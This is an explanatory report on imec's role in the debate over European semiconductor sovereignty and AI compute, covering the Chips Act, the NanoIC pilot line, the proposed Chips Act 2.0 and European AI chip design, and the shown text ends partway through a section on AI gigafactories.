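# imec in the debate over Europe's semiconductor sovereignty and AI compute

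## imec, the chip supply chain and the European Chips Act

imec is a non-profit research centre for chip technology in Leuven, Belgium. Chipmakers from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States do research there together, years ahead of production, on how to make the next generations of chips. The centre has a place in a wider argument in the European Union about technological sovereignty, the EU's term for being able to make its own choices in technology without others being able to coerce it by withholding supplies. Europe does some of the best chip research in the world and builds machines that no advanced chip factory can do without. It nevertheless buys nearly all its AI chips from American companies, which depend in turn on factories in Asia.

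### From design to finished AI chip

An AI chip starts as a design. Nvidia and similar companies are fabless, meaning they design and sell chips but own no factories. Their engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out and check circuits with billions of transistors. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), three suppliers held over 75% of the world EDA market in 2024: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA. Siemens EDA has a European parent, but most of its products derive from Mentor Graphics, an American firm that Siemens bought, so US export controls could apply to it too. The US used such controls against China in May 2025, when it began requiring licences to supply EDA tools to Chinese customers. Europe does very little AI chip design, and US vendors accounted for 96% of AI chips sold in the EU in 2024.

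The next requirement is a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and a fab is mostly equipment. Europe's one commanding position is in lithography, the step that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. EU suppliers hold about 92% of the market for lithography machines, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. For the wider market in wafer-processing tools, the European Commission gives the United States about 40%, Japan 28%, South Korea 24% and the EU single digits. These figures presumably exclude lithography, since ASML alone is one of the world's largest equipment makers.

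Europe's position in materials is more mixed. Japanese firms supply around 90% of photoresist, the light-sensitive film used to pattern chips. Merck of Germany and Air Liquide of France together hold more than half the world market for advanced precursors, the molecules fabs use to build layers a few atoms thick. Europe depends heavily on China for gallium and germanium, two metals important for specialised chips, and China has required export licences for both since August 2023.

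Europe's weakness shows most in manufacturing. The industry groups its processes into generations called nodes, each named after a length, such as 2 nm (nanometres, or billionths of a metre), that no longer measures any one part of the chip. Leading-edge chips are made on the newest nodes; the Commission's 2026 proposal refers to chips below 5 nm, which include AI chips. Fabless companies send their designs to foundries, such as Taiwan's TSMC, which make chips for other companies. In 2023 Taiwan had 77% of the world's foundry capacity at 7 nm and below, and South Korea had the other 23%.

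Those two figures add up to 100% only because they count capacity that outside customers can buy. Intel runs a 3 nm-class process at Leixlip in Ireland, with capacity for about 35,000 wafers a month, but it makes its own products there. A newcomer would have to spend $20–30 billion on a leading-edge fab, keep it close to full, and acquire process knowledge that the incumbents' staff have built up over decades. The European Commission calls the result a chicken-and-egg problem, in which few European companies design leading-edge chips, so a European foundry would lack local customers and nobody builds one. European fabs do well on older nodes, making microcontrollers, sensors and power chips for cars and industrial machinery.

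An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate that market, and no European company is in it.

In the last step, packaging, specialists cut up the wafer, join processor and memory in one unit, seal it and test it. China and Taiwan have 58% of the world's contract packaging and testing sites (a count that doesn't account for size or sophistication), and none of the twenty largest contractors has its headquarters in the EU. Even chips fabricated in Europe are often sent to Asia for packaging. The risk of this dependence became clear in October 2025, when China responded to the Dutch government's intervention in the chipmaker Nexperia with export controls on the company's Chinese sites. The controls stopped Nexperia from bringing back chips that it had fabricated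 in Europe and packaged in China. The European Commission cites an estimate of €5 billion in lost output.

The EU consumed €55 billion worth of chips of all types in 2024 and imported €43.6 billion of that, so domestic production supplied about a fifth. These figures exclude chips that arrive inside finished equipment, which is a large omission for AI because so much of the hardware comes as complete servers.

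### What imec does

imec works upstream of all this. It dates from January 1984, according to Companyweb's *Information about IMEC*, and since the early 1990s it has built its business on research that companies share. In what it calls an industrial affiliation program, several firms pay jointly for work on a technology that is still too far from the market to be anybody's product, and all of them get the results. TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete fiercely for customers and still have people working side by side in imec's cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that chip-making requires. The attraction, as imec's *Annual and sustainability report 2025* (2026) explains it, is that the cost and risk of such work exceed what a single company can carry. Equipment makers join in as well, often contributing their newest tools instead of cash.

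The centre also does research for individual clients, builds prototypes, produces specialised chips in small numbers and backs start-ups. Its IC-Link service guides customers through design and arranges production at outside foundries. imec says explicitly that these activities do not make it a commercial manufacturer. A process that works in Leuven leads to a supply of chips only when a company builds a fab to use it, and the companies best able to do that at the leading edge have their main fabs outside the EU.

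Revenue at imec was €1.2 billion in 2025, according to its *Contact information* page. In 2024 it was a little over €1 billion, of which the Belgian Economic Mission's *IMEC* profile attributes 70% to industry, 15% to the regional government, and 15% to EU and regional programmes. At the end of 2025 imec had more than 6,600 employees and over 600 industry partners.

Luc Van den hove, who had led imec for 17 years and has been its main voice on European chip policy, became chairman of the board in April 2026, and Patrick Vandenameele succeeded him as chief executive. Vandenameele began his career at imec in 1996, left to become a technology entrepreneur and returned in 2017, according to Belga News Agency's *New CEO for nanotechnology centre imec*.

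### The 2023 Chips Act and its results

European policy on chips took its present form after the shortages of the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the continent's car industry more than €100 billion in 2021 and 2022. The Commission proposed the European Chips Act in February 2022, and it came into force in September 2023. The law has three pillars:

- Pillar I, the Chips for Europe Initiative, pays for shared research facilities. Chief among them are five pilot lines, small production lines for developing and testing new processes before a commercial fab adopts them. It also funds advice centres in every member state and an online design platform for small chip companies, which imec coordinates.
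- Pillar II lets national governments subsidise fabs that are "first of a kind", meaning that they bring something the Union does not yet have. The Commission must approve the aid.
- Pillar III set up the European Semiconductor Board, through which the Commission and the member states watch for shortages and coordinate in a crisis.

The European Chips Act's headline figure was €43 billion of public and private investment by 2030, of which only about €3.3 billion was EU money. The rest had to come from national governments and companies, so the Commission had little direct control over where it went or whether it arrived.

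The Act was also supposed to help the EU reach 20% of world chip production by 2030, roughly double its share. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, judged the Act "very unlikely to be sufficient to reach the overly ambitious Digital Decade target" in the title of its report, as quoted in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors’ special report* (2025). The auditors cited the Commission's own forecast that the EU's share of the global value chain would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030.

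These percentages do not all measure the same thing. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the text of the successor law, the European Commission writes that the EU "produces less than 10%" of the world's semiconductors. A footnote explains that this figure covers revenue along the whole value chain, from design software and equipment to packaging, but only for companies with headquarters in the EU. The sale of an ASML machine to Taiwan therefore raises Europe's share of "production", while chips that Intel makes in Ireland do not count. The 20% target concerns the value of chips produced in the Union, whoever owns the fab, so if the Act drew in a dozen foreign fabs, their output would count towards the target but the "less than 10%" would hardly change. Comparing the two figures, as is common in Brussels, gives at best a rough idea of how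 far the EU is from its target.

A third yardstick is physical capacity. The European Commission expects the EU's fabs to grow from 1.07 million wafers a month in 2023 to 1.39 million in 2030, a rise of 30%, if the approved projects go ahead. The world market is growing faster. Global chip sales came to $796 billion in 2025 and forecasters expect $1.51 trillion in 2026, according to *Chips act 2.0* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. Wafers and dollars are not directly comparable, and higher memory prices explain part of the increase. Still, the boom is in AI processors and memory, which European firms mostly do not make. McKinsey, quoted by the Commission, forecasts that AI logic chips will grow by 18–29% a year to 2030 and most other segments by around 3%. Europe could therefore lose market share even if it builds everything it has planned.

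Investment totals depend on how firm a commitment must be to count. Companies have announced or planned about €80 billion of manufacturing investment since the Act. The European Commission says more than €52 billion of public and private money has been committed to production facilities now under way. State-aid approvals for first-of-a-kind plants total less, at €31.6 billion for eleven projects at the end of 2025 and over €33 billion for more than 20 decisions by 17 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*. If those two counts are comparable, the 2026 approvals were mostly for small plants.

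Little of this has gone to the leading edge. The best-known project with that aim, Intel's fab in Magdeburg, Germany, fell through. The most advanced foundry now under construction, in Dresden, will start at 28/22 nm and go down to 16/12 nm, which suits carmakers but is several generations too old for AI processors. The Commission's evaluation of the Act, summarised in its 2026 proposal, found that the research facilities were set up quickly and work well, but that sovereignty "has not yet materially improved" and the difficulty now is getting inventions out of the laboratory and into volume production. Young chip companies struggle to find late-stage private capital, and one part of the Act's start-up fund ran out of money within two years.

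### NanoIC

NanoIC, the largest of the five pilot lines, is at imec. It opened in February 2026 and serves research on chips beyond the 2 nm generation that leading foundries are now bringing into production. The European Commission's *EU invests €700 million in newly opened NanoIC* (2026) puts the total investment at €2.5 billion. The EU provides €700 million, national and regional governments another €700 million, and ASML and other companies the rest, about €1.1 billion. The total is about twice imec's yearly revenue.

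The ministers and commissioners inaugurated the first part of the project, a 2,000 m² extension of imec's cleanrooms. A separate 4,000 m² building was still to come, according to imec's figures in *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC* (2026). The project's centrepiece, ASML's High NA EUV scanner, had not arrived either, and Van den hove told the guests to expect it in mid-March. The scanner's wider-aperture optics let it print finer lines than earlier EUV models can. Over five years the project is to add more than a hundred tools, some of them at partner institutes in France, Germany, Finland, Romania and Ireland.

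Companies and researchers can use the line to test designs, equipment and process steps at close to industrial scale, and they can start before all the tools are in place. In October 2025 imec released a larger version of its 2 nm process design kit, a set of files that describes a process in enough detail for engineers to design circuits for it on a computer. The kit may be the most immediately useful part of NanoIC for university groups and start-ups without access to a leading foundry.

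### Chips Act 2.0

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2023 Act with a new regulation, Chips Act 2.0. The proposal is part of a technological sovereignty package that also includes a law on cloud computing and AI. The Commission says it wants to address overdependence on other countries for the design and manufacture of chips, and poor preparation for supply crises.

The new Act would keep the three pillars and mainly add measures to stimulate demand. The first Act mostly subsidised supply, and its evaluators warned that new fabs might stand partly idle without dependable customers. Under the new one, public buyers could weigh security of supply alongside price when buying equipment for critical infrastructure, and governments would place early orders for advanced European chips. A new category of "strategic projects" would combine public and private money for manufacturing,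 design and supply-chain resilience. The most ambitious is a leading-edge fab that could begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033. Pilot lines would continue, with more pressure to turn their results into commercial plants, and the research programme would add photonics (chips that work with light). The Commission also wants a platform where companies pool supply-chain data for use in crises, and those that take part would not have to answer its separate requests for information.

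None of this is law yet. The 2023 Act remains in force until the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, both agree to the changes. In Parliament the proposal is with the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy, according to the European Parliament's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), a briefing last updated on 20 November. The European Committee of the Regions, which has only an advisory role, adopted its opinion on 2 December and asked for faster procedures and less paperwork, according to its *Chips Act 2.0* notice. Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, met chip companies in Helsinki and urged Parliament and Council to agree quickly, according to the Commission's news report of the meeting.

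## What imec's leaders say about making advanced chips in Europe

Imec's leaders would like to see a leading-edge fab in Europe, but Luc Van den hove and Patrick Vandenameele both give priority to Europe's existing strengths. They would rather persuade a foreign foundry to build the fab than start a European foundry. The Commission's June proposal lists such a fab first among its possible strategic projects and leaves open who would run it.

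### The case for specialising

Van den hove argues that making advanced chips is so hard that a company needs what he calls critical mass to stay in any one part of the business. A few very strong specialists have therefore come to lead the industry, and on this view no region can master every step. "Either you're a winner or you're not a winner," he told reporters in Antwerp in May 2025, according to Science|Business' *Collaboration on semiconductor innovation will continue despite growing trade tensions*. He gave ASML as his example of a winner.

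A new European foundry would face this problem. TSMC spends over $7 billion a year on research and development, according to *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?*, a paper from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. Each year's spending is more than twice NanoIC's entire budget. The argument is much weaker against a European branch of TSMC, which could use processes TSMC has already developed for its plants in Taiwan.

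Van den hove also argues that Europe has its own leaders in chip technology. "You can't make an advanced chip without European technology," he said in 2024, pointing to ASML, the German optics in its machines, imec's research and the equipment maker ASM International. This is true, but American design software is just as indispensable, so Europe and the United States depend on each other.

Van den hove argues that Europe should create more reverse dependencies, his term for other countries' reliance on something only Europe supplies. NanoIC is meant to help. Vandenameele speaks of "trump cards" and concludes that a rival to ASML, if one appeared, would endanger Europe's resilience. Whether Europe could use these dependencies as leverage in a dispute is a separate question.

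A leading-edge fab in Europe is still possible, but for these reasons both men think a company that already has the manufacturing process and the customers should build it.

### From May 2024 to May 2026

Van den hove took his firmest position in May 2024, on the day imec announced it would host the NanoIC pilot line. He warned against seeing the line as a first step toward a European version of Rapidus, a young company backed by Japan's government that was trying to build a commercial 2 nm plant. "I have my doubts whether that makes sense to say it mildly," he said of a home-grown foundry below 2 nm, as Toby Sterling reported for Reuters in *European chip industry must expand supplier, R&D strengths, says imec CEO*. He wanted Europe to keep trying to attract TSMC, Intel and Samsung, and to protect its supply of older chips because China was building a lot of capacity to make them.

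Vandenameele sounded more ambitious in December 2025, four months before he took over. In an interview with the German trade magazine Markt & Technik (Stroh, 2025, *Semiconductor research stays key!*), he said that complete independence was "almost impossible" but that Europe should have the courage to "dream again" of advanced manufacturing. He had interned as a student at STMicroelectronics, which he remembered as the world leader in shrinking transistors at the time, and he thought it right to revive that ambition. He put the cost at tens of billions of euros "just to get started". Much of that would have to be public money, and he doubted that the average European would see its value. He blamed past failures on a lack of political determination.

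Vandenameele was more cautious elsewhere in the same interview. He called persuading an existing foundry the most realistic route and conceded that European demand for the newest processes was low. But he also said that imec could contribute through large foundries "or our own European production capacities", a position more open to a European-owned plant than Van den hove's.

At NanoIC's inauguration in February 2026, Van den hove returned to the subject of reverse dependencies. *New chip pilot line aims to deliver on Europe’s tech sovereignty* (Mereu, 2026) reports that he urged Europeans to connect their centres of excellence instead of competing with one another. In May 2026, about six weeks into the job, Vandenameele told Reuters that Europe's future does not lie in chip production and that it should build on its strengths in equipment and design. This is the reporter's paraphrase in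 *Imec CEO calls for stronger AI design push in EU’s Chips Act* (Sterling, 2026), so it may be blunter than what he said. His main request was for European companies that design AI chips. For advanced manufacturing, he thought the obvious path was to encourage TSMC to expand its Dresden project into a more advanced facility.

The four statements agree that Europe cannot be self-sufficient, that equipment and research deserve support first, and that an established foundry is the best candidate to run a leading-edge fab. They differ in how much the speaker wants that fab. "Dream again" and "the future does not lie in chip production" are hard to reconcile as priorities, though they are compatible if the fab is a long-term hope and design is what Vandenameele wanted from the next Chips Act. All four statements predate the Commission's proposal, the last by two weeks, so none is an assessment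 of the published plan.

imec has an interest in the matter. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are partners in its research, and a subsidised European foundry would compete with them for customers, while money for equipment and research would partly come to imec itself. That is a reason to look for support from elsewhere, and the German Marshall Fund does reach much the same conclusion from outside the industry.

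### The Commission's fab

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) lists the project first among six priority areas. One EU plant would make leading-edge chips and do advanced packaging, which joins several small chips, or chiplets, side by side or in stacks within a single unit. Customers would get guarantees of confidentiality and be able to trace each chip, which matters for defence. The Commission estimates public and private investment at €20–40 billion "depending on the option chosen", plus €3–4 billion to help European fabless companies grow so that the plant has customers.

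The Commission specifies the node only as "leading-edge", though van Gerven (2026), in *EU doesn’t give up on leading-edge manufacturing ambitions*, takes this to mean a fab below 2 nm. The project description gives no timetable, so pilot production between 2030 and 2033 is best treated as a planning assumption. The Commission "may" first launch an informal call for expressions of interest, and a call for proposals may follow.

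The fab would cost 8 to 16 times as much as NanoIC because it would have to process tens of thousands of wafers a month, with few defects, at a price customers will pay. The European Commission wants the fab to build on research validated in the Chips for Europe Initiative, which includes NanoIC. This is close to the inference that Van den hove warned against in 2024.

On the other hand, the Commission also calls for "credible technology and manufacturing partners", domestic and international. If the partner is TSMC, the project could be the same as Vandenameele's Dresden upgrade. If it is a new European company running a process from Leuven, the project is the home-grown foundry that Van den hove doubted. Whether there is a real disagreement therefore depends on the partner, which the Commission has yet to choose.

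Public money would have to cover a large part of the cost in either case. Governments have usually paid 30–40% of the cost of first-of-a-kind fabs, according to the European Commission's impact assessment. At that rate, the plant would need €6–16 billion from the EU and its member states. The EU's share would come largely from its 2028–2034 budget, which is still under negotiation. On 5 November, in *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026), the European Semiconductor Industry Association (ESIA) was still asking for a ring-fenced sum. The fab would also compete for the money with other projects, including a memory plant listed at €15–30 billion in the same annex.

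The impact assessment contains an illustrative calculation of what Europe would get for €40 billion spread over several fabs (a different €40 billion from the upper estimate for this one plant). If the new fabs resembled Europe's present ones, they would produce 222,000 wafers a month and bring in €6.6 billion a year. If one of them were a leading-edge fab, total output would fall by about half, to 108,000 wafers a month, but yearly revenue would rise by as much as about three-quarters, to €11.5 billion. The higher revenue depends on the leading-edge fab finding enough customers, and the Commission writes that the new capacity "would be unsustainable" without matching demand.

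### Who would order the chips

The German Marshall Fund mainly objects that Europe has too few such customers. European manufacturers, especially carmakers, mostly need older chips. The paper recommends spending scarce money on the parts of the supply chain where others already depend on Europe. It adds that AI may need fewer chips than people now expect, and that high energy prices and crowded grids could hold back European data centres.

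The Commission's data support the first point. In 2023 the EU accounted for 39.4% of world demand for automotive chips and 23.1% of demand for industrial chips, and companies in these sectors buy mainly mature chips. Europeans use many advanced chips, but these arrive inside imported phones, laptops and servers, after companies outside Europe have chosen the foundry.

Intel's plan for Magdeburg is the nearest thing to a test of Van den hove's recommendation that Europe woo established manufacturers. Intel intended to spend €30 billion there on making chips more advanced than 2 nm, but cancelled in 2025, reportedly because of weak demand. Critics of the Commission cite this with good reason, but it is awkward for imec too, because Europe had persuaded Intel to come and still did not get the fab. Some of the weak demand was specific to Intel, which has struggled to win outside customers for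 its foundry business anywhere. Its more recent decision to invest €5 billion in Ireland suggests that companies commit more readily to expanding a working site than to starting a new one, which is a point in favour of Dresden.

The European Commission replies that demand is about to change. Cars are moving to powerful central processors, and the Commission expects European carmakers to need them for 6–8 million vehicles a year by 2030. Telecom equipment makers may need up to 1 million advanced processors a year, and industrial, robotics and defence users up to another million in the early 2030s.

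By a rough calculation, making all ten million of those processors would use only about a quarter of the capacity of a European fab the size of Intel's leading-edge line in Ireland, which can process about 35,000 wafers a month. If every processor is large, at 400 mm², a standard wafer yields about 140, of which perhaps 100 work. Ten million would therefore take 100,000 wafers a year, or a little over 8,000 a month. Putting two such chips in each car would still use less than half of the fab's capacity.

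Data centres would therefore have to fill most of the plant. According to the European Commission, they already account for over 18% of European chip consumption and could reach 26% by 2030, and it expects its planned AI data centres to add to this demand. But data centre operators buy processors, nearly always from an American company that decides where to have them made. A new data centre in Spain means more work for TSMC in Taiwan unless Nvidia asks for the chips to be made in Europe or the buyer chooses a European design.

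European design activity is growing from a very low base. The impact assessment includes a 2024 forecast that new European chip designs at 7 nm and below will rise from 38 in 2025 to 194 in 2030, or from 1.2% to 4.1% of the world total. Vandenameele also sees some progress, as imec's IC-Link service now handles 3 nm and 5 nm designs. Given the low base, his preference for supporting designers first makes sense, because their orders would justify building a fab.

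Public procurement looks like a weak substitute. Public buyers could favour suppliers that are "domestic or equivalent", and the equivalent ones include companies from countries with suitable trade or procurement agreements. According to the Commission, such suppliers already provide almost all the chips in EU data centres. The rule may help against cheap Chinese microcontrollers, but it gives a buyer of AI servers little reason to prefer a chip made in Europe.

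Governments could do more by ordering new European products directly. The target for these orders is €5 billion by 2035, or a little over €600 million a year if spread evenly from 2028, and it covers finished products in sectors from cars to health care. By comparison, a €20 billion fab written off over ten years costs €2 billion a year before staff, power and materials.

### Supply as a means of pressure

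The Commission also replies that a fab in the EU would be insurance against governments that use chip supplies for coercion, even if it didn't make commercial sense. The threat is plausible. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on exports of advanced AI chips that applied to more than half of the EU's member states, as Science|Business reported. The United States later rescinded the rule but, as the Commission notes, now promotes exports of a complete American package of chips, models and software, with strict conditions attached.

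A European fab with its own packaging would be most useful if war or an earthquake cut off Taiwan, provided it had stockpiled materials and its staff could run it without help from headquarters. It would offer much less protection against action by the US government, because the design software, many of the fab's tools and probably the chip designs would still be American, and the memory would still come from abroad. This is what Vandenameele's "almost impossible" means in practice. The security argument therefore supports some leading-edge capacity in Europe, but it doesn't show that €20–40 billion is a sensible price for it.

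The premium would also recur every year the plant ran, and higher prices or further subsidies would have to cover it. The EU is the most expensive of the main chipmaking regions. According to the impact assessment, production costs are about 16% lower in the United States and up to 50% lower in leading Asian centres.

### Dresden and the missing commitments

TSMC's Dresden fab is the one concrete starting point for imec's preferred route. Focus Taiwan's *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track* (2026) reports that the builders held a topping-out ceremony on 14 September 2026 and that the head of the joint venture said work was on schedule and within budget. 廖 (2026) reported in *台積電ESMC估2027年底生產*, in Taiwan's Liberty Times, that production should begin at the end of 2027.

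Upgrading TSMC's Dresden fab to make leading-edge chips would be harder than the word "upgrade" suggests. Leading-edge production depends on EUV machines, which the 16/12 nm process planned there does not require, so TSMC would in effect be adding a second, much more expensive fab. Infineon has already urged TSMC to consider a second Dresden fab (Liang, 2026). But Infineon mostly sells power chips and microcontrollers, so a fab that suited it would not necessarily be able to make AI processors.

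The ownership of the Dresden venture points to the same gap. TSMC shares it with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which will also be among its customers and so have a direct interest in keeping it busy. The GLOBSEC US Foundation, the American arm of a Central European think tank, would make this model a strict condition for aid to large fabs. Its paper *The Fab is Not Enough* (2026) states the aim as securing access to leading-edge chips, "not copycat scale", and the companion paper, *The Next Silicon Decade* (2026), treats Magdeburg as a warning against isolated mega-projects. The condition is sensible but hard to meet at 2 nm, because no European company buys enough of those chips to fill the role Bosch and Infineon have in Dresden. A leading-edge fab on this model would probably need American chip designers as co-owners, or a group of carmakers and cloud companies willing to pool their orders.

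The argument over demand will rest on forecasts until companies commit money. The first useful evidence would be a reply to the Commission's call for interest in which TSMC, Samsung or Intel named a node and a sum of its own money. Purchase contracts would be stronger evidence, especially multi-year ones that oblige the customer to pay for a fixed number of wafers whether or not it needs them. If a foundry committed and customers contracted for most of its capacity, the German Marshall Fund's objection would lose most of its force. If only research institutes and governments came forward, Van den hove's doubts of 2024 would apply in full.

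## Whether Europe can supply its own AI compute

"European AI compute" can mean data centres in Europe, AI chips that European companies design, or AI chips that European fabs make. Europe is furthest along with data centres. JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, came fifth in the November 2026 ranking of the world's most powerful machines, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers. A second European machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027. But JUPITER's AI processors come from Nvidia, and no European fab makes chips that could replace them.

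Which of the three matters most depends on the threat. Regardless of who designed the chips, a data centre under European management protects its users if a foreign court demands their data or a foreign cloud company cuts them off. It offers less protection against an export ban. The installed machines would keep running, but the operator could not replace them or add more, and AI chips become outdated within a few years.

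### A European chip made in Taiwan

In a hypothetical case, an EU start-up designs a 3 nm AI chip with American design software. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan and packages it there with South Korean memory, and a data centre in Spain installs it. The table compares this case with the usual purchase from Nvidia.

| What the data centre needs | If it buys from Nvidia | If it buys from the start-up |
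|---|---|---|
| Chip design, price and support | United States | EU |
| Software for running AI models on the chip | United States | EU, if the start-up can write it |
| Software for designing the chip | Mostly United States | Mostly United States |
| Fabrication and packaging | Mostly Taiwan | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea or United States | South Korea |
| Building, power and staff | EU | EU |

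The Spanish data centre no longer needs an American company to sell it processors and update their software. The engineers and much of the profit stay in Europe. The start-up also chooses its own foundry, so it could have a later chip made in Dresden if TSMC ever offered a suitable process there.

The physical supply chain has hardly changed, and a blockade of Taiwan would stop deliveries of both chips. The US government would have less leverage than before, but still a lot. If it restricted design software, as it did for China in 2025, the start-up could keep selling its current chip but would struggle to design the next one. American export rules can also cover chips made abroad with American software or machines.

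In an ordinary shortage, the start-up might even be a less reliable supplier than Nvidia, because TSMC and the memory makers have good commercial reasons to supply Nvidia before a newcomer that wants a few hundred wafers.

### Vandenameele's case for European AI chips

Patrick Vandenameele's main request for Chips Act 2.0 was for European companies that could fill the start-up's role. He told Stroh in December 2025 that Europe remains strong in AI research but largely left hardware years ago, partly because politicians gave too little support to advanced chipmaking. He saw a lot of hype about AI but no bubble, and concluded that Europe must invest in AI hardware if it wants a role in the field. By May 2026, Sterling reported, he was warning that it would be a problem if none of "the Nvidias of the future" were European.

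Much of this argument depends on the claim about a bubble. A chip takes years to design and bring into production, so a company that starts now is betting on demand around the end of the decade. If spending on data centres fell sharply before then, Europe would have paid to enter a shrinking market. Vandenameele answers that AI is here to stay, which may well be true even if investors first lose a lot of money, as they did with the early internet.

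In an interview with SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, he said that Europe's opportunity was "not to replicate what already exists elsewhere". Together with his earlier remark, this suggests he has in mind a European company that leads in some new kind of AI hardware, rather than one that makes what Nvidia already sells.

imec's January 2026 strategy gives a reason to expect an opening for Europe. AI models change within months, but a chip takes years to design, validate and produce, so imec calls it "unsustainable" to build a new chip for every kind of AI. Luc Van den hove expects the next systems to keep learning from experience after their initial training, which would require different chip architectures. imec admits that nobody fully understands yet what those would look like, and has set up a team of a few dozen people, imec.AI-labs, to work on the question.

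The mismatch in speed between AI models and chip development may help Nvidia more than its challengers. Nvidia's processors are programmable and can run most new models soon after they appear. Start-ups usually try to beat them with specialised chips that do fewer things but cost less or use less electricity. Such chips are the most likely to be released after the models they were designed for have been replaced. imec's remedy is to develop logic, memory, packaging and software together and to build systems from chiplets, so that designers can change one part without starting again. That could shorten the delay, but large chip companies, including imec's partners, can use the same approach.

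### What imec offers designers

imec's practical contribution is to make a first advanced chip less difficult. Its IC-Link service began as support for universities and now works with companies too. Vandenameele's example is a 3 nm project that suddenly needs 50 specialised back-end designers, the engineers who turn a circuit into a physical layout that a foundry can make. Few start-ups can hire such a team for one chip, and IC-Link can supply part of it. It also arranges shared production runs, in which several customers put their prototypes on the same wafer and split the cost.

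imec offers design kits for processes that no foundry sells yet. One type lets engineers try out circuits on a predicted future node. Another covers whole systems of chips and supports prototypes on wafers from commercial foundries. Start-ups can use these kits to find out early whether an idea would benefit from the next node.

Vandenameele said this access is crucial for Axelera AI and Openchip. Axelera AI, from Eindhoven in the Netherlands, started with chips that run trained models inside cameras, robots and industrial machines. Openchip, from Barcelona, set out to design processors for supercomputers and AI using RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out. imec also works with carmakers and their suppliers on chiplet systems planned for series production in 2030. Vehicles are a promising market because Europe has large customers there, but chips for cars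 or cameras do not replace the processors in a data centre.

In data centres, American vendors held 96% of the EU market in 2024, leaving 4% for all other suppliers, European or not. The most instructive European attempt to compete came from Graphcore, a British company and so now outside the EU. In late 2021, a system with 16 Graphcore processors trained an image-recognition model slightly faster than an Nvidia system with eight in MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark. Customers nevertheless stayed with the software they already knew. Graphcore reported revenue of only $2.7 million and a loss of about $205 million for 2022, and when it ran short of money its technology passed to a foreign owner, SoftBank of Japan, which bought the company in 2024. Help with chip layout would not have solved either the software problem or the shortage of money.

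### Public money for chip design

The EU's main programme for chip designers is the European Chip Design Platform (EuroCDP), an online platform that the Commission launched in November 2026 and imec coordinates. According to IO+'s *Europe invests €525 million in chip design* (2026), €440 million of its €525 million is for grants, and the other €85 million pays for a cloud platform, support services and open-source design tools. A young company can get up to €100,000 to build and test a first prototype, and a more mature one up to €16 million to move towards commercial production. Twenty start-ups are already in the platform's development programmes.

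A year earlier, the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips (2025) put the Commission's budget for start-ups at €220 million. That is exactly half of the later figure for grants, so the other half is probably national money.

EuroCDP offers companies the cheap access to design tools, shared production runs and training that universities have long had through an older programme, Europractice. Much of the software will still be American. imec's team negotiates terms with the suppliers on behalf of all users, which lowers the price but leaves users dependent on those suppliers. The open-source tools might eventually do more, but commercial suppliers are hardest to replace at 3 nm, where designers need software that the foundry has tested against its own process.

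Fabless companies earn about half of the world's chip revenue, and European firms earn less than 1% of that half, according to *Strengthening the fabless Start-up and SME ecosystem in Europe (CSA)*, a page in CORDIS, the EU's research database. If those shares held in 2025, when chip sales were $796 billion, all of Europe's fabless companies together earned less than about $4 billion.

€440 million would pay for 27 grants at the maximum of €16 million. If each of Vandenameele's 50 back-end designers cost an employer €150,000 a year, together they would cost about €7.5 million a year. One maximum grant would therefore employ them for roughly two years, with nothing left for software licences, ready-made circuit blocks or test wafers. That amount would be useful for designing a small chip for a camera or sensor. A company designing a data-centre processor would need many times as much from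 private investors, and European chip start-ups find late-stage capital the hardest to raise.

Chips Act 2.0 would add larger sums. The European Commission proposes a strategic project on leading-edge chip design, worth €8–12 billion in EU, national and private money, for consortia built around fabless companies. They could design products such as AI accelerators (processors specialised for AI) and chips for supercomputers and cars. The project would guarantee the consortia access to fabrication, either at leading foundries or on European pilot lines at 2 nm and below. The NanoIC pilot line could make prototypes, but not products in volume.

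A separate project covers AI chips and complete systems for European data centres, but the Commission gives no budget for it. Companies would build prototypes of whole server racks, including accelerators, memory, networking and software, and a neutral organisation would compare them on the same tasks. Including software is sensible after Graphcore's experience. But the project ends once the prototypes are tested, and the Commission only expects "take-up" to create demand after that.

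The proposal also introduces "grand challenges", large research programmes that run from an idea to early industrial use. One might aim to cut computing's energy use about a thousandfold. Another would develop processors and accelerators for a European cloud, designed in the EU and, "where appropriate", made there. That wording allows the Commission to count a chip made in Taiwan as a success. Both programmes are tied to matching goals in the Cloud and AI Development Act, the companion proposal on data centres and cloud services, and the Commission may issue joint calls for the research.

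Even €12 billion is modest for this market. Nvidia spent about $13 billion on research and development in its 2025 financial year, while the €12 billion would be spread over several years, several kinds of chip and many companies. It could finance a few serious attempts at a narrower product, such as a processor that runs trained models with much less electricity. It would not be enough to compete with Nvidia across its whole range, and if the Commission divided it evenly among the member states, it would probably not finance a single competitive data-centre chip.

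### The gigafactories and their chips

AI gigafactories, which are data centres for training and running very large AI models, may soon be the largest European buyers of AI processors. EuroHPC JU opened a tender for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) set a minimum size equivalent to 75,000 Nvidia H100 processors for a moderate site and 100,000 for a larger one. The JUPITER supercomputer has the equivalent of about 24,000. The H100 is only a unit of measurement, and bidders should install newer chips.

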